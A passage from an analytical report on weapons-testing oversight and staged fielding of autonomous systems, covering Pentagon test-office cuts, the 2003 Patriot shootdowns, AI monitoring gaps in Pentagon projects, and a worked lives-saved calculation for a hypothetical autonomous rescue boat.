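In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to drop functions the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops, and he estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests.

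Sources differ on the office's original size. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. In the full GAO report, the rows of a table of posts by unit add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

The right baseline for the whole office is 126 posts, a figure Senator Warren's letter attributes to GAO's slides. According to Military Times, the reorganisation abolished two directorates, which the table leaves out. They probably account for the 37 posts missing from the table, although none of these sources gives the directorates' size. The first cut removed 76 per cent of the 126 posts; measured from 89, it would be 66 per cent. By January 2026 the office had recovered to a little over a third of its original size.

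Its oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that it no longer needed to watch some of the rest. The shorter list therefore does not prove that dangerous systems escaped oversight. But the staff shrank faster than the list. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026, counting the restored posts.

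Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more work, some of it in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. An assessor who does not understand jamming may not notice that a drone flew its best runs with the jammer switched off. The office also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months.

The middle tier is probably the weakest point. In February 2026 only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. The staff feared that the armed services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but they named no programme where this had happened. Many of the other 95 or so efforts may be harmless, or well tested by the services themselves.

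Hegseth's order made this gap more likely. He told the office to drop functions that no statute required, and the law does not explicitly require it to oversee middle-tier programmes. The office therefore had the most reason to cut its work on the routes where officials already had the most freedom. GAO suggested that Congress consider adding oversight of middle-tier programmes to the office's legal duties.

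Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cuts or the promised savings. The savings are about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon later proposed for 2027. Repairing one badly flawed weapon could easily cost more than that, but nobody has shown that the smaller office missed a flaw the larger one would have caught.

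The critics also disagree with Hegseth about how to make testing faster. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated short rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the letter, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August.

### The withdrawal of public test reports

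In July 2026 the test office took 25 years of annual reports off its public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The concern is reasonable, since an enemy who reads about a weak radio and a blind sensor may learn more from the two together than from either alone.

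Removing old reports does little to keep their contents secret, because anyone who wanted them could already have copied them. POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site in mid-August, though nothing linked to them, and published its own copies. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that viewing the collection now requires a Pentagon identity card.

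The law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of his annual report. Without public reports, a coast guard or a small ally that wants to buy a tested American boat would have to rely more on the builder's claims.

### Where Congress stands

Congress has pushed for both speed and oversight. The 2026 defence act made large changes to speed up buying, and its section 904 directed the secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House's proposals for the following year as generally friendlier to industry, while the Senate's add more reports and restrictions. Members of both chambers worry that the Pentagon has not used the freedom it already has.

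Drone boats illustrate the conflict. Williams (2026), in *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*, reported in June that the House committee's draft of the 2027 bill would push Navy leaders to develop a clear strategy. The draft would also bar the Navy from accepting any of the boats until it submitted that strategy and a plan for using them, according to Defense Daily. This provision could delay the medium vessels due in 2027 if Congress keeps it. The Navy could meet the requirement by submitting the two documents, without new evidence of how the boats perform in rough water.

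In another part of the draft, the House Armed Services Committee proposed shortening tests by setting up regional test hubs and a central register of public and private sites where the armed services could test their equipment. A builder waiting months for a range that allows jamming might find an available one in another state.

None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with an unrelated bill on voter eligibility attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 14 July the Senate failed to get the 60 votes needed to take up its own version. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expected in November that Congress would settle the policy bill together with the defence spending bill. The deadline for avoiding a government shutdown was 11 December.

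The spending bill would probably lead to more fielding. Senate appropriators proposed $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If Congress buys many more drones while the test office stays at 45 posts, assessors will have even less time for each system.

Amy Henninger, Trump's nominee to lead the office, had her Senate hearing in July. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that Warren asked whether she would add programmes to the oversight list when members of Congress requested it. Henninger promised to review every suggestion but did not commit to accepting them all. That is reasonable for an independent Director, but a cheap drone that nobody in the Pentagon wants to delay may get onto the list only if Congress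 requests it.

### Civil approval in the United States

American law treats firefighting and search and rescue as government functions, so an aircraft that a public agency flies for these purposes can count as a "public aircraft". If it does, the agency decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides where and under what conditions the aircraft may use the airspace, and is mainly concerned with other aircraft and people on the ground. A fire service could therefore have permission to fly an autonomous helicopter over a fire without any outside body having checked that the helicopter can find its target in smoke.

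The FAA usually has to approve the design of a commercial aircraft. For large passenger aircraft, its guidance sets a target of no more than about one failure in a billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure. By the formula for failure-free trials, builders would have to fly three billion hours without such a failure to show that a design meets this target. That would take a hundred aircraft, flying day and night, about 3,400 years.

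Builders rely mostly on analysis instead. They show that two independent parts would both have to fail, and multiply the two small probabilities of failure. This is much harder with learned software, because how often it misreads a scene may be unknown, and two copies of the same program may both misread the same scene. For some small drones, the FAA has accepted a long series of test flights without serious failures, which is closer to the coast guard's approach.

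A government may have even more freedom at sea. The US Coast Guard inspects commercial vessels, but US law generally exempts government vessels from inspection. Section 4171 does not cover the Coast Guard's own boats because the Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The department has its own policy on operational tests for major purchases, but a few rescue boats might cost too little to qualify. The Coast Guard could then buy, use and judge the same boat. It could hire outside engineers to review the evidence, but it would also need to give them the power to publish unfavorable findings.

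The international rules for avoiding collisions apply to the boat in any case. They require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and lawyers disagree over whether cameras and microphones can do this without a person. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, is developing a code for autonomous cargo ships. As of 2025, it planned for a mandatory version to take effect in 2032. The code would not directly cover a small rescue boat.

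GAO has begun to fill part of the gap for civil buyers. Its draft guide, described in ExecutiveGov's *GAO Releases Draft Guide on COTS Testing & Evaluation*, has five steps for testing complete commercial systems before a federal agency buys them. It calls for more testing where a failure could kill people. The guide is advice, so an agency in a hurry could ignore it. Even inside the Pentagon, some of the ten AI projects in one survey did not closely follow such guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

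### Ukraine and the United Kingdom

Ukraine now does much of its learning about new weapons at the front. Its defence ministry "codifies" a new drone by checking the maker's documents and test results, giving the model a stock number and clearing the armed forces to use it. The government simplified this process after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Brave1, a state body that supports defence companies, arranges for units to try new equipment in combat. Since 2025 foreign companies have been able to send their weapons to Ukraine for these trials.

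Soldiers also influence what the government buys. Units upload videos of successful strikes, earn points for them and exchange the points for more drones. A model that works badly soon loses customers, and its maker can find out why within days. Drones used in combat also face real Russian jamming, which no test range could reproduce exactly.

However, the points reward hits, and a video of a hit doesn't show how many drones crashed on the way, so an official who wanted a failure rate would also need a record of every launch. Ukraine accepts this weakness because its soldiers face a high risk of death while they wait, and most of its attack drones are cheap machines that fly towards the enemy. A peacetime coast guard has much less reason to learn this way, because it can send other crews and its machine would operate beside a swimmer.

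The United Kingdom relies more on a named person who must accept the risk. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the work meant to show the aircraft was safe had been "a lamentable job from start to finish". The government then set up the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying independently of the people who buy and fly the aircraft.

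A senior officer known as a duty holder is now personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft in his command. He relies on a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for the rescue boat based on 300 calm-water trials could support its use in calm water but not in heavy seas.

The Nimrod had a safety case too, so the method works only if somebody competent looks for flaws in the case. The method can also make officers too cautious, because investigators will ask about a death that a new boat caused but may never ask about a swimmer who drowned while the boat was in harbour. A duty holder who had to sign an estimate of the lives lost to delay, as well as the safety case, would have to consider both kinds of death.

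In November 2024, the British defence ministry added an AI policy, *JSP 936*, which requires its main organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. Civil boats come under the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. Since 2023, its code for small workboats has included a section on remotely operated vessels without crews. The section sets out what the agency expects for the hull, the radio link and the control station. A boat that chooses its own course would go beyond the section's main scope, so its builder and the agency would have to agree case by case on the evidence for the software.

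## Fielding within limits and watching for failures

If the safety case covers only calm water, the coast guard can still use its boat there. The boat could stay in harbour on rough days while engineers gather more evidence, and officials could raise the wave limit if the evidence justifies it. This is staged fielding, in which officials first release a system in the conditions where it has passed its tests, then more widely as evidence comes in. It saves some lives early, but it works only if somebody enforces the limits and notices when the system fails.

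### Setting limits and keeping a fallback

Officials start by turning the test conditions into operating limits, which are written restrictions on where, when and how crews may use the system. "Calm seas only" is too vague for a station commander deciding whether to launch. If the calm-sea trials included waves of up to 1.25 metres, the limit could be waves below 1 metre at the nearest buoy at launch, with none above 1.25 metres forecast before the boat returns. The gap allows for weather that gets worse during a mission. A bigger gap is safer, but it keeps the boat in harbour on more days when it could have saved someone.

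The coast guard must also choose how to enforce the limit. A commander can break a written rule when no other boat can reach a swimmer in time, and sometimes that will be the right decision. A software lock stops both reckless and justified missions, and a broken buoy could trigger it on a calm day. One compromise is a lock that a commander can override by entering a name and a reason, so that every exception leaves a record.

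The crew also needs a fallback for when the boat fails. A remote supervisor who can take control is the cheapest option, but this works only if the radio link holds and he stays alert. If he watched 100 calm missions a year and the boat failed on one in 500, he would see a failure about once every five years. He would need regular drills with simulated failures to be ready for a real one.

If a crewed boat launches at the same time as the autonomous boat, it can take over within minutes, but the coast guard saves no crew time. If the crewed boat launches only after the autonomous boat has failed, the coast guard needs fewer crews, but the crewed boat takes 24 minutes to travel 10 nautical miles at 25 knots. The coast guard could launch both boats for the first few months, then keep the crewed boat on standby once the autonomous boat has a record of real missions. It should not sell its crewed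 boats in the meantime.

### The first batch and the stopping rule

All the boats run the same software, so a small first batch limits how many people a shared fault can harm. While faults are frequent, it makes more sense for the coast guard to put all its first boats at one station, where crews would gain experience quickly and an engineer could examine a fault the same day. If it instead sent one boat to each of several stations, it would learn sooner how the design performs with different tides, harbours and crews.

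Governments can also lease equipment. DSIAC's *Aligning the Navy’s Fleet Experimentation With Capability Development* proposes trying out equipment that contractors own and operate. A government could then return a bad boat, but the contractor's staff may cope with faults that an ordinary crew could not handle.

Crews should record every mission, including the uneventful ones, so that officials can calculate a failure rate. They should also record near misses, meaning events that could have killed someone but did not, such as a boat that turned side-on to the waves and recovered. Suppose a boat fails on one in 500 calm missions and has 20 near misses for every failure. In 100 calm missions, it would probably have no failures but about four near misses, so officials could learn about a steering problem before it killed anyone.

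Automatic logs record events that a crew overlooks or would rather not report. Crews can add what the logs leave out, such as a swimmer having to push the boat away, but they will report less if they expect blame. Many safety officers would therefore promise not to punish honest reports, even though this makes it harder to discipline a careless crew.

Officials should decide before the first mission how many failures will stop the system's use. After a failure, somebody can usually find a reason not to count it, such as an unusual tide or a new operator, but a limit that everyone accepted beforehand is harder to dispute.

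Officials will withdraw good boats if the number is too low and keep using bad ones if it is too high. In calm seas, a boat that failed on one mission in 50 would kill as many people as it saved. The table compares that boat with one that fails on one mission in 500, the rate the coast guard expects, over the first 100 calm missions.

| Failures that stop use | Chance of stopping a boat that fails on 1 mission in 500 | Chance of stopping a boat that fails on 1 mission in 50 |
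|---|---|---|
| One | 18 per cent | 87 per cent |
| Two | 2 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Three | 0.1 per cent | 32 per cent |

Stopping after one failure catches the bad boat most often, but it also stops the good one almost one time in five. Such a false alarm does less harm at first, when the boats handle fewer missions. If the first batch handles a quarter of the calm missions, a one-month pause leads to an average of 0.3 more deaths, compared with 1.2 once the boats handle all of them. The coast guard could therefore pause after one failure to look for the cause, and withdraw the boat after two.

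Some events, such as a boat speeding up towards a swimmer, should stop use at once even if nobody is hurt. The count of failures also needs a time limit, because even a good boat at full use would fail on about 1.6 calm missions a year, and a rule that never reset its count would eventually withdraw every boat.

Successful missions in calm seas do not justify wider limits, so officials also need trials outside the limits, with a dummy in place of the swimmer. They could allow the boat into all heavy seas after one good set of trials, which would save more lives sooner if the boat is sound. Or they could raise the limit one sea state at a time, which is safer if the boat's failure rate rises steadily with wave height. Either way, someone whose deadline does not depend on the decision should make it, and should be able to narrow the limits again, for instance after a software update.

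### What operators learn in use

Operators try things that no test planner thought of. In an essay for the Center for International Maritime Security, Josh Richards cites Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who launched the Replicator drone effort. She noted that forces using its systems in real environments had found uses nobody considered at the outset.

Richards distinguishes evaluation, which establishes whether a prototype meets a requirement, from experimentation, which can show that the requirement should change. For example, a coast guard might ask for a rescue boat that can reach 30 knots, and get one. After a few months, its crews might report that they spend most of their time lifting tired swimmers out of the water, so a lower deck would save more lives than a faster engine. Testing the boat only against its specification would not reveal this.

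His main precedent is the aircraft carrier. In the 1920s the US Navy experimented with the USS *Langley*, whose captain, Joseph Reeves, changed how crews packed the deck and how quickly they flew, although his aviators thought the methods dangerous. In a 1929 exercise, Reeves took the carrier *Saratoga* away from the main fleet and launched a mock dawn attack on the Panama Canal. The attack showed how far an independent carrier force could strike, but the other side "sank" *Saratoga* three times, which showed how vulnerable a carrier was without proper escorts.

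This is a good precedent for experimenting with sailors before the Navy finalizes its requirements. It gives less support to learning in combat, because the Navy found that weakness in an exercise, where nobody drowned when *Saratoga* "sank".

Auditors at GAO reached a similar view of how the Navy develops autonomous systems. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) is the public version of a secret report from March 2025 and draws on interviews with more than 200 officials. It found that the Navy had worked on such systems for decades but had turned few of these efforts into acquisition programmes. The Navy fixed the requirements early for its two largest maritime projects, a large unmanned ship and an extra-large unmanned submarine. GAO had previously found that this leads to long delays and leaves programmes unable to adapt as needs change.

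Leading companies build a version, let users try it, revise the requirements based on what it can do, and build again. GAO found that experiments were already helping the Navy work out how to use its machines and what to ask for next, but officials complained of confusion about who was responsible for what.

Some of this criticism may be out of date. In December 2025 the Navy set up one office to bring together 47 separate programmes, according to Military Times. GAO also focused mostly on speed and investment, and did not compare how often systems fail, or how many people they kill, under the two methods. Its findings support involving users early, but they do not show that it is safe to leave users to discover serious faults.

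Richards argues that the Navy still fails to capture much of what its sailors learn. In 2023 four unmanned prototypes covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles in five months in the Pacific, mostly under autonomous control, but builders can use that experience only if someone passes it on. He cites a GAO finding from January 2026 that the organisations responsible for operating ships do not consistently take part in planning operational tests. He wants a formal way for operators' objections to change requirements, budgets, software and later production batches. Without one, builders could keep repeating faults that crews have already reported.

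The Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, has warned that plans for deploying unmanned forces are still too fragile for a full hybrid fleet, according to Defense Daily's *CNO Downplays Near Term Unmanned Hybrid Fleet*. His warning is a reason to experiment more with the vessels, but not to rely on them yet.

### What officials may learn too late

Some failures leave no survivor to report them. If the boat passes 20 metres from a swimmer without detecting him, its log will record that it found nobody, and he may drown without anyone knowing the boat had passed him. The coast guard could look for such cases by comparing the boat's tracks with the places where survivors and bodies later turn up. It could also occasionally put a dummy in the water without telling the operators. The boat should send data ashore during the mission, because its log will be lost if it sinks.

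Rare failures can take years to appear. At 1,000 missions a year, a fault that kills someone on one mission in 10,000 would take an average of ten years to show up. If a first batch handled only a quarter of those missions, the average would be 40 years. No stopping rule can catch such a fault in time, although near misses with the same cause may reveal it.

By the time a fault appears, the government may own many copies of the machine. If a repair costs $50,000 a boat, it costs $100,000 for two boats and $5 million for 100. A software fault is cheaper to fix across a fleet than a cracked hull, though engineers still have to test the fix. Officials who have paid for 100 boats may be tempted to decide that the fault is minor.

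In an earlier report, GAO wrote that the Navy intended to build prototypes of its uncrewed vessels and address technical problems before buying them in large numbers. A buyer can also limit the cost of later repairs by ordering a second batch only after the first has been in service through a winter. The builder may then charge more, because it has to keep workers and suppliers waiting between batches.

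### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Troops had already used the Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War.

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to Ali al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it descended, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar signals) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. The Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

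FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although it seemed to the airmen to be working normally. This failure need not have been fatal by itself, but the Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so an aircraft coming in to land could fit them. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that the rules for opening fire were also not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists further contributing factors, including crew training and the routing of aircraft.

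The battery was also reportedly working in "autonomous mode", which for a Patriot means without a link to headquarters. The soldiers still launched the missile themselves. According to FlightGlobal, vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, and its operators were newly trained. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the computer classifying the aircraft and the missile destroying it. Headquarters might have identified the Tornado in that time if the crew had been able to ask.

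A day or two later, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed the battery's radar. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, investigated these incidents. It blamed poor identification systems and a failure to combine data from Patriot radars and other sensors. According to SpaceNews, it also concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

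The Army already knew about the identification problem from the system's poor performance in many training exercises. The Board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never led to a robust fix, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, so the two shootdowns were roughly one in 20,000. A peacetime commander could have waited years to see one. But the weakness behind them was common enough to appear in exercises, where each misidentified aircraft was a warning and nobody was killed.

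Withdrawing every Patriot after the Tornado's loss would have been hard to justify. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. In 1991, a single Scud had killed 28 people at Dhahran. Fox News reported that the Defense Science Board still judged the Patriot a "substantial success".

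Commanders could have set a narrower limit, such as allowing a battery without communications to fire only at ballistic missiles unless someone else confirmed the target. That would probably have saved the Tornado, but it would have left the battery exposed to real anti-radiation missiles. Iraq's air force never flew during the invasion, but commanders could not count on that beforehand. The limit would not have saved White, because the computer misclassified his jet as a ballistic missile.

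The Board's call for more human control also has a weakness, because a person can catch a machine's mistake only with information from another source and enough time to use it. Soldiers did decide to fire at the Tornado, but they had little to go on except the computer's classification and the lack of an IFF reply. The rescue boat's remote supervisor would be in the same position if he saw only the objects its software had labelled. He should also see the unprocessed camera picture, where he might notice a swimmer the software had missed.

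### How limits and warnings break down

Crews are most tempted to break a limit when somebody is drowning in conditions that exceed it. Suppose a commander sends the rescue boat into 2-metre waves, beyond its limit, and it brings the swimmer back. The next commander may conclude that the boat is safe in 2-metre waves. But even a fragile boat would complete three heavy-sea missions in a row about one time in three, so a station could come to trust it in heavy seas before the first death.

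Signs of this include overrides that become more common each month, missions logged just below the limit, and records missing the wave height. Punishing the commanders may only make them report less honestly. If crews keep needing the boat in 2-metre waves, the coast guard should test it there soon and keep a crewed boat ready until it has the results.

Warnings can also fail to reach crews, or be too vague to act on, as the Patriot office's warning before Dhahran was. A useful warning tells the crew what to do and when, for example "restart the system every eight hours". An inspector can check whether warnings are getting through by asking crews to state the current limits. Other signs of trouble are stations running different software versions and two stations discovering the same fault weeks apart.

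Records are useful only if somebody reads them, and even then slow changes are easy to miss. If the boat took 2 per cent longer to detect a swimmer each month, no single month would cause alarm, but after a year it would take 27 per cent longer. A US National Institute of Standards and Technology study of how AI systems are monitored after release found that logs were scattered across different systems, gradual decline was hard to detect, organisations had few ways to share information about incidents, and qualified specialists were in short supply, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. A coast guard can avoid part of the problem by naming someone to review the boat's logs and a deputy to cover absences. Unread reports and cancelled review meetings are signs that nobody is really responsible for the review.

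### Risk and monitoring in ten Pentagon AI projects

In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said theirs had not. Seven said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after fielding, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

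A team that identified a risk may simply have looked harder than the four teams that reported none, so its project is not necessarily more dangerous. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because continuous monitoring is one of the practices the Pentagon encouraged in a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the memo was not binding and that some of the projects were at an early stage. An official on a project years from use may reasonably not know who will monitor it, but the same answer about a system that is nearly ready suggests that nobody has been assigned to monitor it.

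Ten projects are enough to show that this uncertainty exists in the Pentagon, but not how common it is. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one project each, and cautioned that the results do not represent the whole department. Even if it had picked the ten projects at random, a result of three in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The totals also do not show whether the three officials who did not know about monitoring were among the six whose teams had found risks, which would be the most dangerous combination.

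Most of the answers predate the current push for speed. GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, so the survey cannot measure what that strategy changed.

Outside suppliers can make monitoring harder too. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force respondent complained of too little visibility into the data and algorithms of companies' proprietary models. A buyer can still count such a model's failures but may be unable to find their cause. Buyers should therefore negotiate access to logs and test data before signing a contract.

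By February 2026 the Pentagon office that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A working council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems in this area did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced during the gap. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but as of 22 October it had done neither.

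## Comparing the options in a worked calculation

The coast guard could start using its rescue boat everywhere immediately, keep it in harbour until engineers have tested it in heavy seas, or use it only in calm seas during the tests. Officials can choose by estimating how many lives each option would save over the same two years, but they first need to know what a test result is worth.

### What a test is worth

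A test is worth the delay when its result could change the decision and the expected gain from changing it is larger than the loss from waiting. If officials would field the boat whatever the result, even a well-run test cannot save anyone. American law allows officials to field major weapons that fail their operational tests.

The standard way to calculate this value comes from Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an uncertain fact before the decision. The value of the information is the expected result with the clairvoyant's answer minus the expected result without it. No real test of the same fact can be worth more than this difference.

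In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs. The company can use the rival bid to decide whether to win the contract and at what price, but it can do much less with better knowledge of its costs. The value of information therefore depends on what the recipient can do with it, as well as on how uncertain they were before.

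Without further information, the coast guard should use its boat only in calm seas, because heavy-sea missions would on average lose slightly more lives than they saved. This would save 28.8 lives in two years (2 × 14.4). Now suppose the coast guard could learn for certain on the first day whether the design was sound. It would use a sound boat everywhere and save 60.8 lives, and would use a fragile one only in calm seas and save 28.8. On average it would save 51.2 lives, 22.4 more than without the information.

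Engineers would take six months to find the same answer. If the boat is sound, it would have saved 8 people in heavy seas during that time, so the delay leads to 5.6 more deaths on average (0.7 × 8). The test would still save 16.8 lives on average.

More trials in calm seas would be worth almost nothing by this measure. Officials should stop using the boat in calm seas only if it would fail on more than one mission in 50 there. The coast guard's boat has already completed 300 calm trials without a failure, and a boat that failed on one mission in 50 would have only about a 2 in 1,000 chance of doing that.

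Some health economists want drug regulators to use the same rule. In *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025) propose that the evidence for a new drug is sufficient once patients would lose at least as much health from further research as they would be expected to gain. In one of their invented cases, 500 patients a year need treatment and a further trial would take two years. Patients who went without the new drug during the trial would lose about 127 years of healthy life in total. Later patients would gain about 435 years because doctors would be less likely to give them the wrong treatment, so under the proposed rule the regulator should ask for the trial. The researchers calculated that gain from only ten random draws, so the case illustrates the method but provides little evidence about real drugs.

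### The options over two years

The simplest comparison assumes that six months of testing in heavy seas always shows correctly whether the boat is sound or fragile. The coast guard then uses the boat everywhere if it is sound and only in calm seas if it is fragile.

| Net lives saved in two years | If the boat is sound | If the boat is fragile | Average, with a 30 per cent chance that it is fragile |
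|---|---|---|---|
| Field everywhere and never correct the decision | 60.8 | −51.2 | 27.2 |
| Field in calm seas only and never test further | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Keep the boat in harbour during the test | 45.6 | 21.6 | 38.4 |
| Field in calm seas during the test | 52.8 | 28.8 | 45.6 |

The average for fielding the boat everywhere is 2 × (0.7 × 30.4 − 0.3 × 25.6) = 27.2 lives. If the boat stays in harbour during the test, it works for only a year and a half, but always in the right conditions, so the average is 1.5 × (0.7 × 30.4 + 0.3 × 14.4) = 38.4 lives. Using it in calm seas during the test adds another 7.2 lives, which brings the average to 45.6.

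Those 7.2 lives do not depend on the design, so officials who disagree about the design should still agree to use the boat on calm days, unless doing so interferes with the test. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, describes cases where it makes sense to hold a treatment back, such as when doctors would find it hard to stop using it or when early approval would make it harder to collect more data. A coast guard with only one boat could also find it harder to collect data, because the boat is not available for a trial while it is out on a rescue.

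If the boat has to stay in harbour during the test, and the test takes longer than about ten and a half months, the coast guard would do better to skip the test and use the boat in calm seas for the whole two years.

Testing first, with the boat in use on calm days, saves more lives than fielding everywhere without correction if the chance that the design is fragile is above one in 11, or about 9 per cent. An official who started from 10 per cent should still test first, but would expect to save less than one extra life by doing so (50.4 against 49.6).

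Real tests are sometimes wrong. With the error rates of the 20-trial test, the average for using the boat in calm seas during the test falls slightly, from 45.6 to about 44.9. Howard noted that information can also be wrong because its source is incompetent or dishonest, and officials would find that risk much harder to quantify.

### Letting failures in service correct the decision

The comparison so far is unfair to people who want to field sooner, because no coast guard would leave a fragile boat in heavy seas for two years. Suppose instead that officials field the boat everywhere, recognise after *t* years that it is fragile, and withdraw it from heavy seas while keeping it in use on calm days. A fragile boat would then save 28.8 − 40*t* lives. A sound boat would still save 60.8, so the average is:

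*0.7 × 60.8 + 0.3 × (28.8 − 40t) = 51.2 − 12t*

This is more than the 45.6 lives saved by testing first if *t* is less than 0.47 years, or about 5.6 months.

The same reasoning works for any chance *q* that the boat is fragile. If the boat is sound, fielding it everywhere at once saves the 8 people who would have died in heavy seas during the test. If it is fragile, fielding it everywhere costs 40*t* lives. The two options are equally good when the average gain equals the average loss:

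*8 × (1 − q) = 40t × q, so t = 0.2 × (1 − q) / q*

| Chance that the boat is fragile | Time within which officials must withdraw it from heavy seas |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 21.6 months |
| 30 per cent | 5.6 months |
| 50 per cent | 2.4 months |
| 70 per cent | 1 month |

A fragile boat would fail in heavy seas about five times a month, so an attentive coast guard should notice long before 5.6 months have passed. If officials withdrew the boat after six recorded failures, it would be in use for about 1.2 months on average. Fielding everywhere at once would then save 50 lives, 4.4 more than testing first. On these invented figures, there is a good case for fielding at once as long as somebody counts the failures and acts on the count.

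The case for fielding sooner weakens quickly if crews do not record failures. If they recorded only one in five, officials would need six months to reach the same count, and testing first would save more lives. Crews could miss that many without lying, because a boat that never detects a swimmer may leave nothing to record. Officials also have to act on what they know. The US Army had seen the Patriot system misidentify aircraft in many exercises before the system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

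Officials can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a sound boat after a run of bad luck, which the formula leaves out. If they had a one in four chance of doing this early on and never reversing the decision, the average loss would be 5.6 lives. That would cancel the whole advantage of fielding everywhere, even if they recognised a fragile boat on the first day.

The length of the test matters just as much. With one rough day in five, the 20 trials would take only 25 days on average. Officials who fielded the boat everywhere would then have to withdraw a fragile one within about 23 days to do no worse than testing first. People who want to test first can therefore strengthen their case by testing faster.

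The coast guard could also field the boat everywhere and run the six-month test at the same time. The test would reveal a fragile design after six months even if nobody had counted the failures. In that worst case, the average is 45.2 lives, almost the same as for testing first. But by then the fragile boat would have killed about 30 people in heavy seas and saved about 10.

The test might also never finish. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, a proposal for assessing health technology that grew out of work on surgical robots, warns that early adoption is often a "research killer". Once hospitals use a technology every day, there is less drive and financial interest in collecting more evidence about it. A coast guard that plans to test while fielding everywhere should therefore pay for the test and book the range in advance.

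### Who has a reason to notice failures

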